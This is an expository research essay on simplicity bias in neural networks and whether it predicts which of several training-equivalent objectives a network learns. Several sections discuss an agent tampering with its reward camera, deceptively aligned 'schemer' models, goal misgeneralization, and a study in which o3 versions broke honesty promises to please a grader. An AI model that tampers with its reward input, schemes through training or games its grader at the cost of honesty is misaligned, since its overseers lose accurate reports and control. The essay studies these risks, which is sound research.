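An earlier version of the same work, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), includes two functions of five binary inputs that look equally simple. The first copies the fourth input, so its outputs, listed in order, are 0011 repeated eight times. The second outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal, which gives 1001 repeated eight times. A network trained on half of the 32 cases could learn the first function but generalized less well on the second. The second function also never appeared among 10⁸ random networks.

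Such cases are common in other maps too. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) found that simple outputs with unusually low probability come from inputs that are themselves simpler than average. Since most inputs are complex, these outputs can't have much probability in total. But this limit on the total doesn't help much in predicting whether a network will learn one particular rule.

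Checking whether two bits are equal is the smallest case of parity. For a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, the full parity is their product. Other parities multiply only some of the numbers. If the target is known to be a parity, solving linear equations can identify which one from a number of examples proportional to d. A network with one hidden layer of d + 1 ReLU units can compute the full parity exactly.

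Gradient descent has trouble finding those weights. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the target, regardless of the architecture. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) recounts that, in the 2017 paper's experiments, a network did no better than guessing on 30-bit inputs.

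That proof doesn't explain why a fixed target such as the full parity should be hard to learn, since there is nothing to identify. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) answer this in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian starting weights and noisy gradient descent. Flipping any one input bit reverses the parity but usually doesn't change whether a given hidden unit is active, so the contributions of the original and flipped inputs to the gradient nearly cancel. For 100 bits, their bound puts the typical correlation between the parity and a random unit's activity below 0.00001. With gradients this small, the noise dominates and the weights move almost at random. They prove that escaping this random movement takes a number of steps exponential in the number of bits, though the constants in the theorem make it informative only for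 parities of several hundred bits or more.

Different starting weights can remove the difficulty. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network learns the full parity efficiently if its hidden weights start at 1 or −1 instead of Gaussian values. If the input x differs from a unit's weights w in k of its d places, then w·x = d − 2k, and the parity of x is the parity of w times (−1)^k. The unit's weighted sum therefore determines the parity of x, and only the output layer has to learn how to compute one from the other. The network still learns the parity if these starting weights are perturbed by up to about 1/d. The function, its shortest program and the architecture are the same for both kinds of starting weights, so none of them explains why training succeeds with one and fails with the other.

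Networks can also learn parity when they see most of the cases. In the 2023 experiments, they learned seven-bit parity from 100 of the 128 cases, but did worse than guessing on five-bit parity with 16 of the 32 cases. A preference for giving similar inputs the same label would explain the worse-than-guessing result, because inputs that differ in one bit always have opposite parity.

### How architecture changes what is simple

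Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave many kinds of networks random weights and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways: how rapidly the output varies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses. The three measures largely agreed:

| Lower complexity | No effect | Higher complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU and similar activations | Width | Tanh, sine and Gaussian activations |
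| Small weights | Size of bias terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalization, residual connections | | Depth, multiplying activations together |

ReLU networks stayed simple at every depth and weight size, so depth and large weights affect simplicity mainly in networks with other activation functions. The same pattern appeared in an untrained GPT-2, a transformer language model. Switching its activation function to ReLU made its random output more compressible, and switching to tanh or sine made it less compressible.

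These differences carry over to training. Teney and colleagues trained networks to classify lists of whole numbers by their sum modulo 10, 7 or 4. ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three cases but generalized only for 10, where the label changes least often as the sum grows. Some networks with other activations learned all three if the researchers multiplied the input to each activation by a suitable constant.

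In another experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a colored band, and both predicted the label equally well. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations relied on the color when the constant was small, and more on the digit when it was medium. The shortest programs for predicting the label from the color and from the digit were the same in both cases, so ranking the two rules by program length could not have predicted both results.

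Replacing ReLU with a sine alters only a few characters in a program that simulates the network, so the constant c in the coding bound barely changes, but the volumes in the bound can change enormously. This dependence on the activation function also limits the volume hypothesis, the claim that good solutions fill most of the space of perfect fits. Teney and colleagues could not reproduce Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check results with a network designed to have no preference for slowly varying functions. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation.

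### Circuits and running time

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long a program runs. A few lines of code can scramble a number a million times with the same rule. In an ordinary network, an input passes through each layer only once, and each layer has its own weights. A ten-layer network therefore can't repeat the scrambling a million times, and if it uses one operation in five layers, its weights must encode the operation five times. This makes a network's complexity closer to that of a circuit, which is measured by the number of operations and how many have to follow one another. The limit applies to a single pass, since a language model can take more steps by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back.

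Some of the evidence fits a circuit measure of simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that more probable functions also tend to have shorter logical expressions. Seven-bit parity has a short program but is very complex by this measure. A list of the cases that give a 1 has 64 entries, and none can be merged because no two differ in just one bit. However, the logical measure and Lempel–Ziv complexity mostly agree on the functions that random networks produce, so we can't tell from the correlation which one matters.

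Schmidhuber's speed prior measures a program's complexity as its length plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. A 100-bit program that runs for 2⁶⁰ steps scores 160, while a 140-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps scores 150 and counts as simpler. A network's depth is a stricter limit, because a shorter program can't make up for needing more layers than the network has.

Yet parity is also fast to compute, and a small circuit of d + 1 ReLU units is enough to compute it. Neither running time nor circuit size explains why gradient descent from Gaussian weights fails to learn it. To be learned this way, a rule must also have partial versions that already lower the loss, so that training can approach it gradually. Parity has almost none, because knowing all but one of the bits is no better than knowing none of them.

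## Can a simplicity argument tell which objective a network learns?

No simplicity argument can yet reliably tell which objective a network learns. Arguments about learned objectives usually concern the length of a goal's description, while the theorems about gradient descent concern norms, margins and rank. A classifier small enough to solve exactly relies more on the cue with larger numerical values, regardless of which cue is easier to describe.

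### What past rewards leave open

In Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's example, the agent's past rewards fit both the world-state hypothesis (reward equals the number on the box) and the signal hypothesis (reward equals the number the camera reads). By Bayes' rule, each new reward multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. That ratio is 1 as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. More rewards under that condition would leave the odds unchanged, so only the agent's prior can favor one hypothesis.

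In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that the prior must not make the world-state hypothesis far more plausible than the signal hypothesis from the start, though it needn't favor the signal hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter's article in The Decoder describes an agent with such a prior as lacking "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world. If the agent plans rationally and can experiment with little sacrifice, it will test the two hypotheses, for example by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its algorithm treats whatever number the camera reads as reward, so the test refutes the world-state hypothesis, and the agent then maximizes the number the camera reads.

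An example shows how large a difference in simplicity would prevent the test. Suppose each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability. Running the test gives up one unit of reward, and if the signal hypothesis is true, knowing this adds half a unit at each of the next million steps. The test is worthwhile if the signal hypothesis has a probability above 1 in 500,000, so its description can be up to about 19 bits longer than its rival's. Doubling the number of steps raises this limit by one bit.

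Cohen thinks a simplicity argument works for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a hypothesis that includes the Earth and a computer that judges the game. But an agent that works in the world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the signal hypothesis adds little complexity. Designers could try to make that hypothesis more complex by sometimes covering the box and pressing a button to cancel the false reward. The signal hypothesis would then need an exception for the button, which the world-state hypothesis wouldn't need. Cohen would like researchers to study whether such exceptions could add enough complexity to favor the world-state hypothesis.

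This argument is about an agent that forms explicit hypotheses and tests them. A trained network might do neither. In that case, the relevant prior is the training process's preference among networks.

### Why training's preferences matter

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) considers a model that has a different goal from the intended one and behaves well only to get through training. During training it behaves the same as a model with the intended goal, so the data can't distinguish them. Hubinger concludes that inductive biases determine which one gradient descent finds.

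Simplicity alone can predict which objective a network learns only if different training runs produce similar models, which Hubinger calls low path dependence. He cites grokking as evidence for it, along with Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD and random sampling favor similar functions. Under high path dependence, the outcome depends on the course training takes. His evidence for this includes copies of BERT that generalized differently after fine-tuning on the same data. He leans slightly toward low path dependence but considers both plausible.

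Even a linear model can show high path dependence. Suppose the model predicts reward as w₁ times the number on the box plus w₂ times the number the camera sees. The two numbers are always equal in training, so gradient descent with squared loss changes both weights equally. A run that starts with weights (0.5, −0.5) ends at (1, 0) and uses only the number on the box, while a run that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1) and uses only the number the camera sees. But with logistic loss on separable data, the starting point eventually stops mattering.

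Hubinger (2019), in *Inductive biases stick around*, argues that inductive biases do not matter less as models and datasets grow. His evidence is double descent, a pattern in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. During the second fall, the networks already fit the training data perfectly, so the improvement must come from which of the possible perfect fits training selects.

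Hubinger also infers that the larger networks are simpler. He reasons that if two hypotheses fit equally well, Occam's razor implies that the one that generalizes better is simpler. This inference leaves the kind of simplicity unspecified. A commenter on the post points out that a tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth, and that rounding a model's weights shortens its description without making it smoother. So even if SGD is biased toward smooth functions, it need not be biased toward goals with short descriptions.

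### How much would a simpler goal save?

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether simplicity favors schemers, models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A great many long-term goals could motivate scheming, so training could pick a very simple one. A model that pursues the intended goal for its own sake has no such choice. Carlsmith distinguishes three meanings of "simple" in this argument:

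- Re-writing simplicity: the network's algorithm would make a short program in a language such as Python.
- Parameter simplicity: the network uses few parameters to encode the algorithm.
- Trivial simplicity: the outcome has a high prior probability.

Under the last meaning, "simpler goals are more likely" is true by definition and so predicts nothing. The function prior P(f) has the same problem if one uses it both to measure a function's simplicity and to argue that the function is likely. Carlsmith finds parameter simplicity the most convincing basis for the argument, because a goal that takes fewer parameters leaves more parameters for other work that earns reward.

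But he estimates that the saving is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. A schemer doesn't save even that much, because it still has to represent what its trainers want in order to act as if it shared their goal. It can save only on the "pointer", the part of the network that specifies which concept is the goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to name one. At one parameter per bit, the average pointer takes up at most one twenty-billionth of the model.

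Whether 50 bits matter depends on how training selects for simplicity. They are a negligible share of the model's capacity, but if each extra bit halves the probability that training selects a goal, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith doesn't assume that SGD works this way. The experiments that compare SGD with random sampling have tested this only for whole functions on short lists of inputs, so they provide little evidence about pointers inside a large model.

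Scheming may also need extra parameters for planning, such as working out when to stop cooperating. Carlsmith also doubts what a strong bias toward simple goals would imply. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with the hydrogen goal. It might not if goals that come up in training are simpler to point to, but that would also favor the intended goal and reward itself.

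Occam's razor is also harder to justify for goals than for facts. Real-world patterns tend to be simple, which may be why a preference for simple functions helps networks predict. But Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* notes that, unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" for a simple guess to match. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be quite small.

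### Can we count goals instead?

According to the counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behavior. This reasoning doesn't depend on which goal is simplest. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answers to those problems, and nearly all of them fail on new ones, but the network still generalized.

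They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor any. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle.

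Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of functions. There may be only one function that fits a line, but many programs compute it, because one can add any amount of irrelevant code. For the addition problems, suppose that every program is 20,000 bits long and that the computer ignores whatever follows the working part. If addition takes 1,000 bits, 2^19,000 programs add correctly. A table of the 992 answers takes more than 14,000 bits, so fewer than 2^6,000 programs memorize them in this way. The programs that generalize therefore outnumber these by a factor of more than 2^13,000.

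This answers the objection about overfitting, but it also makes the counting argument a simplicity argument, since more programs produce a goal with a shorter description. Applying it to a network requires knowing how many parameter settings produce each goal, which is unknown.

Carlsmith replied that the absence of overfitting doesn't count against scheming until someone names the property that training prefers and shows that schemers lack it. If that property is simplicity, the question is again whether schemers are simpler.

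Belrose and Pope suggest using the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change. A schemer would go against this tendency, because it must change its behavior sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. This is a better kind of argument because it starts from a measured bias, though Teney and colleagues found that the bias depends on the activation function. The argument also doesn't help with the box and the camera, because an agent that tracks the camera can follow the same rule before and after someone covers the box.

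Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals exist apart from behavior. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Natural selection couldn't separate the two aims where the dots were usually flies. In their view, there is no hidden fact about the frog's goal, and selection only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This view makes the question one about behavior but doesn't answer it. An agent that tracks the box and one that tracks the camera would act differently once a sheet of paper could come between the box and the camera, and a capable agent can put it there. Belrose and Pope list which patterns from the training data prevail in unfamiliar situations as an open question.

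### What flatness and volume say about the two hypotheses

Flatness depends only on the training loss, and the training data contain no case where the box and the camera disagree. In the linear model of reward, the Hessian is the same at (1, 0), which tracks the box, and at (0, 1), which tracks the camera, so the two solutions are equally flat.

A different architecture can make the fit for one objective flatter than the fit for the other, for reasons unrelated to what the objectives track. Suppose the weight for the box is a product of three parameters and the weight for the camera is a product of two, with the numbers scaled so that their average square is 1. The smallest possible trace of the Hessian is 3 for a fit that uses only the box and 2 for one that uses only the camera. If the two weights exchange architectures, the box fit becomes the flatter one, although the data and both hypotheses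 are unchanged. The learning coefficient is 1/2 at all of these fits, so it doesn't distinguish them either, though it could differ between objectives in a larger network.

Volume can distinguish the hypotheses if the list of inputs includes cases where something covers the box. The two behaviors are then different functions, and each has its own P(f). But many agents could pursue the same objective with different plans, and each would compute a different function. The volume of an objective is the sum of the volumes of all these functions, so calculating it requires first deciding which functions count as pursuing that objective.

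Existing methods don't measure this total. Mingard and colleagues estimated probabilities for lists of 100 labels. Scherlis and Belrose's local volume covers only the neighbourhood of one finished network. In the 2026 tests on a billion-parameter language model, estimates of the learning coefficient mostly reflected curvature.

One could train one agent to track the box and another to track the camera, then compare their local volumes on data where the two agents agree. That would show which network is surrounded by more parameter settings that behave similarly on that data, but not how often ordinary training would find either objective. Program length isn't a reliable guide to that either, because networks can fail to learn rules with very short programs, such as parity.

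### Two cues of different sizes

For margins, a small classifier gives an exact answer. Suppose every training example has two cues that both predict its label perfectly, one of size 1 and the other of size k. Positive examples are (1, k) and negative ones are (−1, −k), so a score of at least 1 requires w₁ + kw₂ ≥ 1. The shortest weight vector that achieves this, whose direction gradient descent approaches under logistic loss, is

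w = (1, k)/(1 + k²)

On the input (1, −k), where the cues conflict, the score is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²). This is negative when k > 1, so the classifier follows the larger cue.

Adam without its small constant ε instead favors the weights whose largest coordinate is as small as possible. These are w = (1, 1)/(1 + k), and they give a score of (1 − k)/(1 + k), which is also negative. Volume favors the larger cue too, though less decisively. Among random Gaussian weights that classify the training examples correctly, a share of (2/π) arctan k follow the larger cue when the cues conflict.

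| Size of the second cue, k | Score on (1, −k), gradient descent | Score on (1, −k), largest-coordinate norm | Random fits that follow the second cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −0.60 | −0.33 | 70% |
| 10 | −0.98 | −0.82 | 94% |

If the first cue comes from the box and the second from the camera, the classifier follows the camera when k = 2. Recording the camera's number in units four times as large reduces k to 0.5, and the classifier then follows the box.

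Minimizing the two norms can lead to different predictions when the cues conflict and one of them also changes in strength. Suppose k = 2 in training, but the new input is (1, −0.8). Gradient descent's weights, (0.2, 0.4), give a score of −0.12, so the prediction follows the second cue. The weights that minimize the largest coordinate, (0.33, 0.33), give a score of 0.07, so the prediction follows the first.

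The classifier is only an illustration, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning differs from it in several ways. A deep network builds its own cues from camera images, so the sizes of those cues depend on what its earlier layers have learned. Rewards don't label the correct action, and an objective has to guide many decisions in a row. Most importantly, the agent's actions affect its future data. If it ever covers the box during training, its reward will follow what the camera shows, and the two hypotheses will no longer fit the data equally well.

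## What do experiments show about which of two matching objectives is learned?

When two cues or goals fit the training data equally well, networks tend to adopt the one they can learn early. That one often has the shorter description too, so it is hard to tell whether early learning or simplicity explains the choice. Some experiments separate these explanations and show that the order of training tasks and the range of tasks a behavior helps with can also affect which goal a network learns.

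### Networks that ignore the harder cue

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed for a boundary that uses only that cue and classifies as accurately as possible. If positive examples have values above 0.1 and negative ones have values below −0.1, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate across five bands of values, the boundary needs four.

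In one experiment, each example had 50 cues, and each cue predicted the label perfectly by itself. One cue needed a decision boundary with a single linear piece, and the other 49 needed four pieces. After training, shuffling a cue among the test examples broke its link to the labels. The networks scored 0.5, the same as guessing, when the simple cue was shuffled, and a perfect 1 when the other 49 were, so they relied only on the simple cue. Networks also relied on the digit alone when each image showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck.

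In another dataset, the networks used only the simple cue, even though it allowed at most 95 percent accuracy and the others allowed 100 percent. The preference for the simple cue also led to small margins, since a boundary that used all the cues would have been farther from the examples. This doesn't contradict the margin theorems, which guarantee only a stationary point for nonlinear networks.

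The design doesn't separate simplicity from speed of learning. A single threshold is probably also the quickest cue to learn. Once a network separates the classes with it, the gradients are small and hardly push the network to learn anything else.

Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) measured how well a feature can be read from an untrained network's activations, which comes closer to measuring ease of learning. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, training could increase reliance on colors, shapes or textures that were relevant to the task and already partly readable. This measure depends on the architecture and the starting weights, so it can rank features differently from program length. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) treats complexity and learning order as separate influences.

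### Flatness and volume when cues compete

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared competing cues by flatness, volume and description length. Their training images showed simple objects whose color, shape, size and orientation each predicted which of three classes the object belonged to. The test images combined these cues in new ways, so that the size, color and shape of a small blue triangle, for example, pointed to different classes.

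Networks of all three architectures tested relied most on color. In two of the architectures, they relied on it so completely that their answers matched the other cues only a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These rankings varied little over ten random starts.

Training on the ambiguous images rarely produces a network that uses an unpopular cue, so the researchers trained networks on every combination of cues, with labels that followed the unpopular one. These networks also fit the ambiguous images, so the researchers could compare them on those images with networks that used the popular cue. The popular solutions tended to be flatter and took up far more of parameter space, and the popular cues had lower estimated Kolmogorov complexity.

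This is the best evidence that the cue a network learns can be the simpler one in several senses at once. But it doesn't show which sense matters, and differences in confidence could account for some of the difference in flatness. Networks also don't always favor color. Teney and colleagues shifted them from relying on a colored band to relying on a digit by changing a constant in the activation function.

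Two studies found that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) makes networks rely less on simple cues, the opposite of what we would expect if flatness and simplicity were the same preference. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) trained networks on data with an easy linear cue and a hard spiral one. SAM learned both well, while SGD learned the spiral poorly. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (2024) also attributes SAM's advantage to a weaker simplicity bias, and reports that repeating examples with slowly learned features improved performance. Because SAM doesn't always end at a flatter solution, these results are stronger evidence about SAM than about flat minima.

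### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning produces the same ambiguity in goals. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right end during training and gave the only reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still navigated competently to the right end and often missed the coin.

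"Go right" is arguably the simpler goal because it doesn't require recognizing a coin. But moving right also helps at almost every step of a successful episode, whereas the coin's appearance could matter only near the end. The agent also has to learn to move right before it can collect any reward. Simplicity, frequency and early learning therefore all favor learning "go right."

The more often the coin appeared in random places during training, the less often the agent ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect them anywhere. When the two goals fit the training data equally well, the agent learned to go right, but fairly limited evidence was enough to overcome whatever favored that goal.

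### The learning coefficient of two goals

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, measured the learning coefficient λ while an agent moved from one goal to another. They replaced the loss with the regret G, the best possible average return minus the agent's own. They proved that, for an idealized Bayesian learner after n episodes, the free energy has the same form as in supervised learning, about nG + λ log n. A simpler policy, meaning one with a lower λ, can therefore have lower free energy at first despite its higher regret. The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting point, which is true if the environment has no randomness after the start and the network can represent an optimal policy.

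The agent was a mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. When the cheese is always in the top-left corner, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn the same reward, and agents learn to go to the corner. In the main experiment, 60 percent of levels put the cheese in a random place. Training typically went through three stages, with these average estimates over 25 runs:

| What the agent does | Estimated λ |
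| --- | --- |
| Moves up or left with equal probability | 28.4 |
| Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it can | 126.2 |
| Goes straight to the cheese | 328.7 |

At each transition, regret fell and the estimate rose. The formula shows how the last transition could come later if the goals rarely conflict. If heading for the corner has a regret 0.1 higher than going to the cheese, the formula favors the simpler policy for about the first 20,000 episodes. If the difference is 0.01, it favors that policy for about 250,000.

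However, these estimates don't apply when the goals fit equally well. If the cheese is always in the corner, the regret doesn't depend on what the agent does when the cheese is elsewhere. A cheese-seeking network could lose the ability to find cheese elsewhere without increasing its regret, so many more of the nearby parameter settings would be equally good, and its λ might be far below 328.7. Testing whether the corner-seeking policy has the lower λ in that case would require estimating λ for both policies with the cheese always in the corner.

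Frequency could also explain the order of the stages, because the cheese was in the corner far more often than anywhere else. When every position is equally likely, the agent does not go through the corner-seeking stages. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found in a similar environment that agents handled more cheese positions when more of the training levels separated the two goals.

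### What a flat policy guarantees

In reinforcement learning, a flat solution is one where the return barely falls when the parameters change. According to *Flat-RLVR* (2026), Lee and Yoon showed in 2025 that agents with flatter reward are more robust to uncertainty in actions, states and rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a version of their proof for actions. This version assumes that the policy adds Gaussian noise of fixed size to its chosen action, and that small parameter changes can shift the action in any direction. Under these assumptions, a policy that is robust to parameter changes is also robust to changes in its actions.

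This helps an agent pursue a goal despite disturbances, but it doesn't determine the goal. An agent that runs to the right end and one that seeks the coin could both recover from a push, and both would earn the same training return as long as the coin stayed at the right end. *Flat-RLVR* applies SAM to language models after their initial training, but its purpose is to keep reinforcement learning from narrowing the range of their answers.

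### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross could be seeking red things, crosses or only red crosses. They tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the more popular object in about 90 percent of pairs left out of the fit.

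Shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of what Scimeca and colleagues found. If color has the shorter description in both experiments, description length cannot explain both results. The cross was also the most influential feature, even though another shape was a plus sign, which is a cross turned by 45 degrees and has a description of about the same length.

Most of the agents trained on two goals in sequence. They still valued a feature learned in the first stage after the second, even if the second goal didn't share it. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Each goal's description is the same in either order, so the goals' simplicity cannot explain the difference. Brown and Young predicted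 the preferences fairly accurately with a model that has only a few variables, which it adjusts to increase reward through the same sequence of stages.

### Language models and their graders

Companies train language models on many tasks, using an automated grader to score the outputs. A model could learn to do what its developers intend or what it believes the grader rewards, and the two look alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's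 implied the reverse.

In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers also gave the models beliefs about harmless preferences in coding style. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more on average, though the trend varied between evaluations. The models' behavior changed little over the run when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, so it is unlikely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

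The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis partly because it is a simple goal, but says the same reasoning supports several related goals. Simplicity alone also doesn't explain why o3 shifted toward following the grader during training, unless that goal became easier to represent as the model learned more about graders. Højmark and colleagues instead emphasize that following the grader is useful because it scores well in many environments. Following the grader and doing what its designers intended may also not have fit o3's training equally well, since a model that follows the grader scores higher whenever the grader rewards something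 unintended.

### How a behavior spreads during training

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how behaviors, or traits, spread even when the reward doesn't depend on them directly. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait's growth depends on its covariance with success. For a trait that appears in a share p of a model's answers, the covariance with reward is

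p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

If answers with a trait earn 0.2 more reward on average than answers without it, the covariance between the trait and reward is 0.05 when half of the answers show the trait, about 0.002 when 1 percent do, and zero when none do. In simulations with a small table of action probabilities, traits that correlated with reward became more common, but only if the policy already displayed them. This kind of training therefore can't select a goal that never affects the model's behavior, however simple the goal is.

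*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a related framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, with enough variety, reward-seeking dominates even if it starts out very unlikely.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training has 200 batches, divided equally among several environments, and each batch multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in its environment by 1.1. A general strategy works in every environment but starts with a millionth of the weight of each specialized strategy, which works in only one.

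| Number of environments | Final weight of the general strategy relative to a specialized one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 28 |

The general strategy wins because it benefits from every batch, despite a starting disadvantage equivalent to about 20 extra bits of description. But doing what the developers intend is also a general strategy, so this argument doesn't explain why reward-seeking would beat it. In CoinRun, variety helped because some new levels put the coin away from the right end. Adding tasks for a language model doesn't separate the grader's judgment from the developers' intentions this way if every new grader rewards exactly what the developers want.
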